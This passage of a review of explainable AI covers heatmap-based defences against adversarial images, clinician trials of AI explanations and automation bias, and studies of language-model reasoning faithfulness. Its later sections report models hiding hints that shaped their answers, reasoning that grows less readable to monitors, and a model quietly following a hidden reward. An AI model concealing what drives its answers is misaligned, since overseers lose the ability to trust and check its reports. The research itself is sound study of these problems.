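$$\tilde D(x, x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert I(x,y) - I(x',y)\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne y} p_i(x')\,\lVert I(x,i) - I(x',i)\rVert_1.$$

If an attack succeeds, the class it has moved the image into usually gets the largest weight. Training then minimises

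$$L(x) + \gamma\, \tilde D(x, x'),$$

where $L(x)$ is the error on the untouched image and γ is 0.01. In one version of the method, $x'$ is the altered image that changes the heatmaps most. In the other, it is the altered image that causes the largest classification error. Both versions search for a worst case at every step, much as adversarial training does, but neither includes the error on attacked images in the quantity it minimises.

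The experiments used CAM heatmaps and 200-step attacks on the trained networks. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into broad classes such as "fish" and "monkey".

| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | Restricted ImageNet, untouched | Restricted ImageNet, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5% | 6.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 17.0% | 79.0% | 7.0% |
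| Penalty, true class only | 68.5% | 6.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty, largest heatmap change | 73.5% | 27.0% | 66.0% | 28.0% |
| Penalty, largest classification error | 69.0% | 29.0% | 65.5% | 26.5% |

The penalty on the true class alone was nearly useless on CIFAR-10, as expected from the argument about single-class checks. IG-NORM, the earlier method for steadying integrated gradients, also leaves out the other classes. On handwritten digits attacked at an ε of 0.3, a network trained with IG-NORM had 0.5% accuracy, compared with 79% and 84.5% for the two versions of the new penalty.

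The comparison with adversarial training is weaker evidence. Each figure comes from only 200 test images, so chance could move a result like 27% by about six percentage points either way. The 17% for adversarial training is also low compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reached at the same ε in 2017. The network here was a very narrow version of a standard design, which probably lowered the result. On another, smaller CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, adversarial training reached 28.5% and the two versions of the penalty reached at most 26%.

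On Restricted ImageNet, the networks were trained with an ε of only 0.003, about a tenth of 8/255, so the 7% for adversarial training measures accuracy against attacks far larger than any used in training. The penalty did much better against these attacks, but accuracy on untouched images fell from 79% to about 66%. The results on digits follow a similar pattern. Adversarial training was ahead at the ε used in training, with 89%, but at an ε of 0.4 its accuracy dropped to zero, while the better version of the penalty still gave 38.5%.

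Training a network to keep its heatmaps steady therefore seems to make it more robust, particularly against unexpectedly large attacks, but it is less clear that the explanation itself is responsible. Limiting the change in a heatmap also limits the change in its total, which is the class score, and a network whose scores hardly change under attack is robust by definition. Comparing this method with a penalty on score changes alone would show what the heatmaps add.

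### Comparing an image with its own noisy copy

A detector that lacks the original image can make its own image for comparison. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding random noise to the incoming image and measuring how much the class scores and integrated gradients change. It learns the normal range of these changes from untouched images, so it needs no examples of attacks. Several earlier detectors learned from the heatmaps of attacked images, which ties them to attacks the developer already knows.

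Attacked images are more sensitive to noise than untouched ones when the images are simple pictures of digits, but Bhusal and colleagues found that on larger photographs the untouched images are often more sensitive. They suggest that these untouched images lie close to a boundary, while an attack pushes an image into a region far from the training data, where a little more noise makes little difference. In that case, the sign of an attack is an explanation that changes too little when noise is added.

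For a standard CIFAR-10 network, PASA reached an AUC of 0.98 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 82.2% of those images but only 12.8% of images from an ordinary multi-step attack at 8/255, although it improved as the attacks grew larger. Against attacks that limit the total Euclidean change, its AUC was 0.59, not far above guessing.

The researchers then tested attackers who knew about the detector, with an ε of 0.1:

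| What the attacker tries to keep normal | PASA's AUC | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 26 seconds |
| Class scores | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 28 seconds |

Every attack still fooled the classifier on every image. Bhusal and colleagues call PASA's performance competitive, and its AUC of 0.69 beat the four other detectors they tried on the same images, which scored between 0.35 and 0.59. But 0.69 is too low for a system that has to reject attacks without bothering many ordinary users, and 28 seconds of computing would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one image to get through.

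The true figure may be even lower. The attacker tried to reproduce the original image's heatmap, which PASA does not use. PASA checks only whether the explanation changes by a normal amount when noise is added. An attacker who targeted the size of that change directly would have an easier goal.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Most newer detectors have strong results against attackers who don't try to evade them. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, protect a model that looks for malicious traffic from devices such as cameras and smart appliances. They compute SHAP values for undisguised malicious traffic and train a second network to compress and reconstruct them. If this network reconstructs the SHAP values of new traffic badly, the system treats that traffic as disguised. The detector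 significantly outperformed an existing method, but the study's three attacks target only the traffic model.

*GradID* (2025) uses the gradients of a network's parameters instead of its input features, and reports catching over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10. It lists as a limitation that it focuses on attackers who don't adapt. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 against a multi-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network and 0.972 against AutoAttack. Both attacks are strong tests of a classifier, but neither is designed to evade a detector. AmI also had excellent results when it had been tested only on attacks of this kind.

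Tests against adaptive attackers are more common for other kinds of detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) evaluates a detector based on a network's internal features, with four attacks that each target the classifier and the detector together.

Readers can also judge a detector's claims without attacking it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the attacked image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search can always succeed because the original image is within that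 distance. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, where a robust detector accepts only correctly labelled images, so the label is right.

The search would take far too long on a real network to be a practical defence. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Likewise, a detector that claimed more than about 75% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would imply a classifier better at 8/255 than the current leader on RobustBench.

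## Whether explanations help doctors catch a model's errors

A person still has to decide what to do with an input that a detector flags as suspicious, and most errors a hospital model makes don't involve an attacker, so the main safeguard in everyday use is the doctor who reads the output. Automation bias can severely weaken this safeguard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

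The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Biased models with heatmaps of chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised survey experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (sudden, severe difficulty breathing), including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. According to The Hospitalist,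 the first two cases came without a model's predictions, the next six came with them, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists the three biases. One model always predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always predicted a high likelihood of COPD when a particular filter had been applied to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diseases were standard. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

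The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. The researchers expected clinicians to recognize the bias from these heatmaps and recover some of their lost accuracy.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73.0% |
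| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The best estimate is that the heatmaps offset only about a fifth of the harm. McKnight's Senior Living reports an improvement of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, though a modest benefit is still possible. The harm came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, which is the mistake the biased models made.

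The experiment was an online survey, so no real patient depended on the answers, and the participants were younger than average. Clinicians might check a model more carefully on a ward, or less carefully if they are in a hurry.

### Why the heatmaps may have failed

The clinicians may not have realised that the heatmaps pointed to the wrong place. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to treat a highlighted bone as a warning, and might assume that the model has detected something subtle.

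Another possibility is that any explanation, whatever its content, makes a prediction more convincing. If this were the main effect, heatmaps should have raised accuracy with the standard model and lowered it with the biased one. Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both models, so a large effect seems unlikely. The average could still hide a smaller one if heatmaps reassured some clinicians and alerted others to errors.

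The heatmaps may also have lacked the information doctors needed. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted bone that the model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80. The filter is even harder to show in a heatmap because it can affect the whole X-ray, like the blurred backgrounds that heatmaps failed to reveal in tests by Adebayo and colleagues. A clinician who correctly distrusts a heatmap has learned only that the prediction is unreliable, and still has to diagnose the patient while ignoring the prediction on the screen.

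The researchers assigned the heatmaps at random, so the experiment can measure their effect, but it can't distinguish between these reasons. The six groups differed only in which bias they encountered and whether they saw heatmaps. Adding a group that read a plain description of the bias would have shown whether missing information was the problem, and adding one that saw heatmaps unrelated to the model would have shown whether explanations persuade people regardless of content. Jabbour's team suggests that text might work better than images and that clinicians may need more training with explanations.

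### Noticing errors in a readable model

An explanation can be complete, accurate and easy to read without helping people notice errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats, and the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price for all but one of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

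The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. To create an obvious mistake, the researchers made up a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the weight for bathrooms stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no weights (p = 0.003), even though they were in the best position to spot the problem. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

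Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without weights, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept people who were busy with the weights from noticing that the flat was unusual. Their last two experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that a flat was unusual.

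This is a problem for Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. A readable model avoids unfaithful explanations, but its users may still overlook its errors. However, the evidence is limited because the participants were not professionals and the test of error detection used only two unusual flats. An auditor with time to study the weights might well question the weight for bathrooms.

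### Better accuracy without better judgement

Explanations can make a doctor who works with a model more accurate without helping the doctor recognise the model's errors. Suppose the two disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 80 of them. If an explanation persuades the doctor to adopt the model's answer on 10 of the 100, chosen at random, the doctor will on average gain 8 right answers and lose 2.

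Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in earlier studies explanations helped only when the model alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. They therefore used models about as accurate as their participants. If a person and a model are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so the person gains nothing by switching to the model's answer at random. An explanation can then help only by showing people when to switch.

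In experiments on three datasets, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and the evidence for this effect is stronger here than in the Michigan experiment. The two results are compatible because Jabbour's team chose heatmaps meant to look wrong, while an ordinary explanation of a wrong answer may look sensible.

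### When checking costs less than redoing the task

The best evidence that explanations can help is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which treats over-reliance as partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the model against what they stand to gain.

Suppose a model is wrong one time in 20, and each mistake is as bad for the user as losing 40 minutes. A check that always catches the mistake then saves an average of two minutes per prediction. If checking takes five minutes, the user will reasonably accept the prediction unchecked. An explanation makes checking worthwhile only if it cuts the check to less than two minutes. If the model improves until it is wrong only one time in 100, even a one-minute check takes longer than the time it saves. People may therefore check less as models improve, and miss a larger share of the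 remaining errors.

The experiments fit this account. When the task was harder, people who saw explanations used them and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw only predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-reliance rose. A larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced over-reliance. Participants also gave up some of their pay to get explanations that were easier to understand.

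This suggests that explanations help people catch errors if they make an answer much quicker to verify than to work out, and if the person has a reason to verify it. A mark on an X-ray where a model has detected a fracture could meet the first condition, because a doctor can look at that spot to see whether the bone is broken. It would not help with a fracture that the model missed, since finding that means reading the whole image. The heatmaps in the Michigan experiment probably did not meet the first condition, because a clinician cannot confirm pneumonia from a highlighted area alone and still has to weigh the symptoms, history and laboratory results.

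### Reviews and trials from 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Its comparison of predictions with explanations against predictions alone included 7,706 participants. Haag measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread among participants (the standard deviation). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gap of 0.9 points.

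| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions or no help, low-risk studies | 0.62 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| Explained predictions or predictions alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the model's prediction. Explanations add a small benefit, which is largest in the least reliable studies. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag measures overall accuracy, so the average does not show how often people caught the model's errors. A small gain could come from people accepting more of the model's advice, whether right or wrong, as with the doctor who switches at random.

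Evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In others, an explanation of wrong advice lowered their trust, which is the desired result. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

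*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the more encouraging results. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease. The difference was statistically significant, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better.

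*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, even though they came last, when any practice effect would have helped. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that also used heatmaps, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

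Studies may disagree partly because only some of them tell people whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They compared each human-AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the team did worse, with an effect of −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received explanations and learned the correct answers, the estimate was +0.30, though its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

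Feedback plausibly helps, because people need to see some correct answers to learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. Feedback teaches people only about errors they have seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the true prices of ten flats during training, but these were ordinary flats, so participants could not learn from them about the model's error on the flat with three bathrooms. Doctors may also wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never find out.

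### Hiding doubtful predictions instead of explaining them

Since heatmaps did so little to offset a bad prediction, the Michigan group next tried not showing it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with the same condition. Each began with three cases without a model. In the next six cases, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The results for the diagnoses that the model got wrong, together with a few correct predictions that the system also withheld, were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

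| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% (47–75) | 40% (18–67) | 31% (22–42) |
| Predictions shown | 50% (36–65) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (31–53) |
| Predictions withheld | 55% (40–69) | 41% (19–68) | 42% (31–53) |

The second column of percentages is the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians treated for it, and the third is the share of patients with a disease whom they left untreated. Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without a model, but missed treatments stayed high. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although everyone in that group had first confirmed that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

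The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the rise in missed treatments. The test also favored the method, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and so withheld every wrong one. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and doctors would still see some of them.

Withheld predictions seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used a decision-support tool before. Among these clinicians, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher when the model withheld its prediction than when they had no model. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, it was 13 points higher. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference may not come from experience with such tools.

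## Language models that explain their own answers

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient gets the diagnosis and the reasons for it from the same model. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including its own. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the logarithm of the answer's probability is a sum:

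$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model produces a 200-token answer through 200 predictions, and a developer has to decide whether to explain one of them or all of them together. Text has no pixels to highlight, so feature attribution needs some changes to work. The most common explanation is instead the reasoning the model itself writes.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

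Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. The steps are part of the input when the model computes its answer, so they can affect the answer.

A justification that a user requests after a model has answered cannot have affected the answer. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan because the word "unemployed" appears in the file, and the user then asks why. The model generates its reply from the file and the recommendation, so it may give a plausible explanation about debts that played no part in the recommendation.

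Reasoning written before the answer can be irrelevant to it too. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake in the reasoning, it probably did not depend on that step. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

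Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model translate a question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The program certainly produced the answer, but nothing explains why the model wrote that program. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed in code.

### Adding a hint to the question

The standard test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with biased prompts, such as ones that included an answer from a supposed expert. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers on difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection without appearing in the models' reasoning.

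Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases.

In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for each question. In four of the hints, Young presented that answer as a Stanford professor's preference, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, the one the grading system expected, or one obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. In the other two,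 Young put the answer in a metadata tag or moved it to position A.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question without a hint, and the professor hint then points to C:

| Answer with the hint | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | Anything | Not counted, because the answer did not change |
| D | Anything | Not counted, because the hint pointed elsewhere |
| C | Gives the professor's opinion as a reason | Faithful |
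| C | Gives only reasons from chemistry | Unfaithful |

If 100 questions produce 60, 10, 18 and 12 cases in these four rows, the faithfulness rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The other 70 cases don't affect it. A faithful score means only that the model disclosed the hint, and the rest of its reasoning could still be inaccurate.

### Rates for twelve models

A text hint changed 10,276 answers, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented each answer as dependent on the hint. A second procedure searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent the unclear cases to three other language models.

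| Model | Phrase search and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
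| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Model size explained little of the variation. One procedure ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and the other ranks it seventh, and no human-labelled sample shows which is more accurate. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), concludes that rates from studies with different classifiers are not comparable. This helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies.

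The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Answers changed | Phrase search and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Metadata tag | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Stanford professor | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |

The professor hint shows how the two procedures differ. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge found that it presented the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer in only about half the cases. Someone who reads a mention of the professor knows the hint was there and can run the question again without it, so the higher figure may be more relevant to that reader.

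The low rate for the earlier-answer hint may be partly an artefact. Any change to a prompt can change an answer, and if the new answer happens to match the hint, the test counts the case as influenced by the hint. Moving the target to position A produced 186 such changes in 5,976 runs. If accidental changes were equally common with the earlier-answer hint, removing them would raise its rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would make little difference to the rate for the unauthorised-key hint.

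All of these hints were misleading, and models may treat helpful ones differently. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests with misleading hints could therefore overstate how much a model discloses in ordinary use, where most of the information in a prompt is presumably helpful.

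Users also often see only the final answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt's request to select one option didn't invite the model to discuss the evidence. In either case, the reasoning is a better place than the final answer to look for what influenced the model.

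Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still expose a problem, but reasoning that mentions no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

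### Gradients for words

Attribution methods don't rely on what the model writes about itself. To use gradients, a developer needs inputs that can change by small amounts, and words can't. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the developer computes how the log probability of the answer changes with each of those numbers.

This gives thousands of gradients per token, which the developer must reduce to one score. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.6). Gradient × input gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.6 = 0, so the token seems irrelevant. The length of the gradient is 0.67, so by that measure it matters. Developers can also explain a contrast, such as why the model wrote "guilty" instead of "innocent", by taking the gradient of the difference between the two log probabilities. The cost is one forward and one backward pass for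 each quantity, so separate explanations for all 200 tokens of an answer need 200 backward passes. (Attention weights are cheaper to read off, but they have the instability described earlier.)

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used gradients to measure how features inside a model affected its answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a software tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Gradient attributions showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and affected the answer more than the tool's result did. The model had worked out the answer in advance and did not disclose this in its response. The researchers say that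 methods of this kind may take more resources than the text translations they were checking.

### Removing passages from the prompt

A developer can also delete a passage from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. The hint test does the reverse, adding a piece of text and comparing the answers. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, report that such methods have identified words in a prompt that triggered biased output or that someone had planted to corrupt it. They also warn that the methods can require a lot of computation and that deleting text can leave an unnatural prompt.

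Removing one passage at a time from a prompt with ten passages takes 11 runs, including one with nothing removed. The median reasoning length for Young's models ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, so 11 runs would generate roughly 9,000 to 42,000 reasoning tokens. Computing exact Shapley values would take 1,024 runs.

A test that needs less computation keeps the original response and recomputes its probability without the passage, which takes one forward pass per deletion. This can mislead if a reasoning model has already copied a date from the deleted passage into its reasoning, because the model can take the date from there and the passage will seem unimportant. To avoid this, the developer has to let the model write its reasoning again without the passage. Even then, two passages that state the same date will both look irrelevant when removed one at a time, as income and savings did for the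 approved loan.

### Finding influential training text

Tracing an output to training data is harder, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the curvature table in the influence function formula would have about $7 \times 10^{20}$ entries. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the table by adding up products of gradients from several points during training:

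$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_t(z) \cdot \nabla L_t(x),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $z$ a training example and $x$ the output to explain. If the gradients for $z$ and $x$ are (2, 1) and (1, 2), their product is 4, and a training step on $z$ with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the error on $x$ by about 0.4. An example with the gradient (−2, 1) has a product of zero and no effect.

Lee and colleagues note that TracIn and its variants poorly predict what would happen if developers removed a training example. Influence functions estimate this effect more directly, but researchers dispute their accuracy because the estimates rely on assumptions that rarely hold for language models. Data Shapley, which applies Shapley values to training examples, takes so much computation that researchers have used it only on smaller models. Outsiders usually can't use any of these methods on a commercial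 model, because its developer keeps the training data private.

Plain text search can work well when the training data are available. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, researchers had trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the software that scores models during training. An automated investigator with access to the first stage of the training data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. It did worse when it could search all the data, because it focused mostly on the later stages. The search succeeded because the investigator guessed the right phrase. Text search also doesn't measure how much each document influenced the model.

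### Translating internal activity into text

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token it processes. A newer approach trains a second model to describe these activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about them, such as what instructions the original model is following. The training requires examples with known answers, which are hard to collect.

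Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, needed no known answers for their main training stage. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing $R(z)$.
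3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error, $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$.

The researchers reason that a description must contain much of the activation's information if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. They measure success as the share of variance explained. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

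A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a description is true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, which kept the descriptions readable.

One description of a poem about a rabbit wrongly stated that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch such an error by checking the original text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with.

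### How researchers check the translations

Some checks use facts the researchers already know, such as a user's occupation that is clear from the conversation. The NLAs recovered such facts more often as training went on, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also used a language model to check the descriptions' claims against the original text. Broad claims about the topic were true more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking whether an individual claim was true.

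To test whether the descriptions relied on a hidden code between the two copies, the researchers shuffled the descriptions' points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The most direct test is to change the description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one example, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

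In another case, the researchers asked for an odd number while the system prompt (the model's background instructions) indicated a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not include the answer it produced. But the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

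### Signs that a model recognises a test

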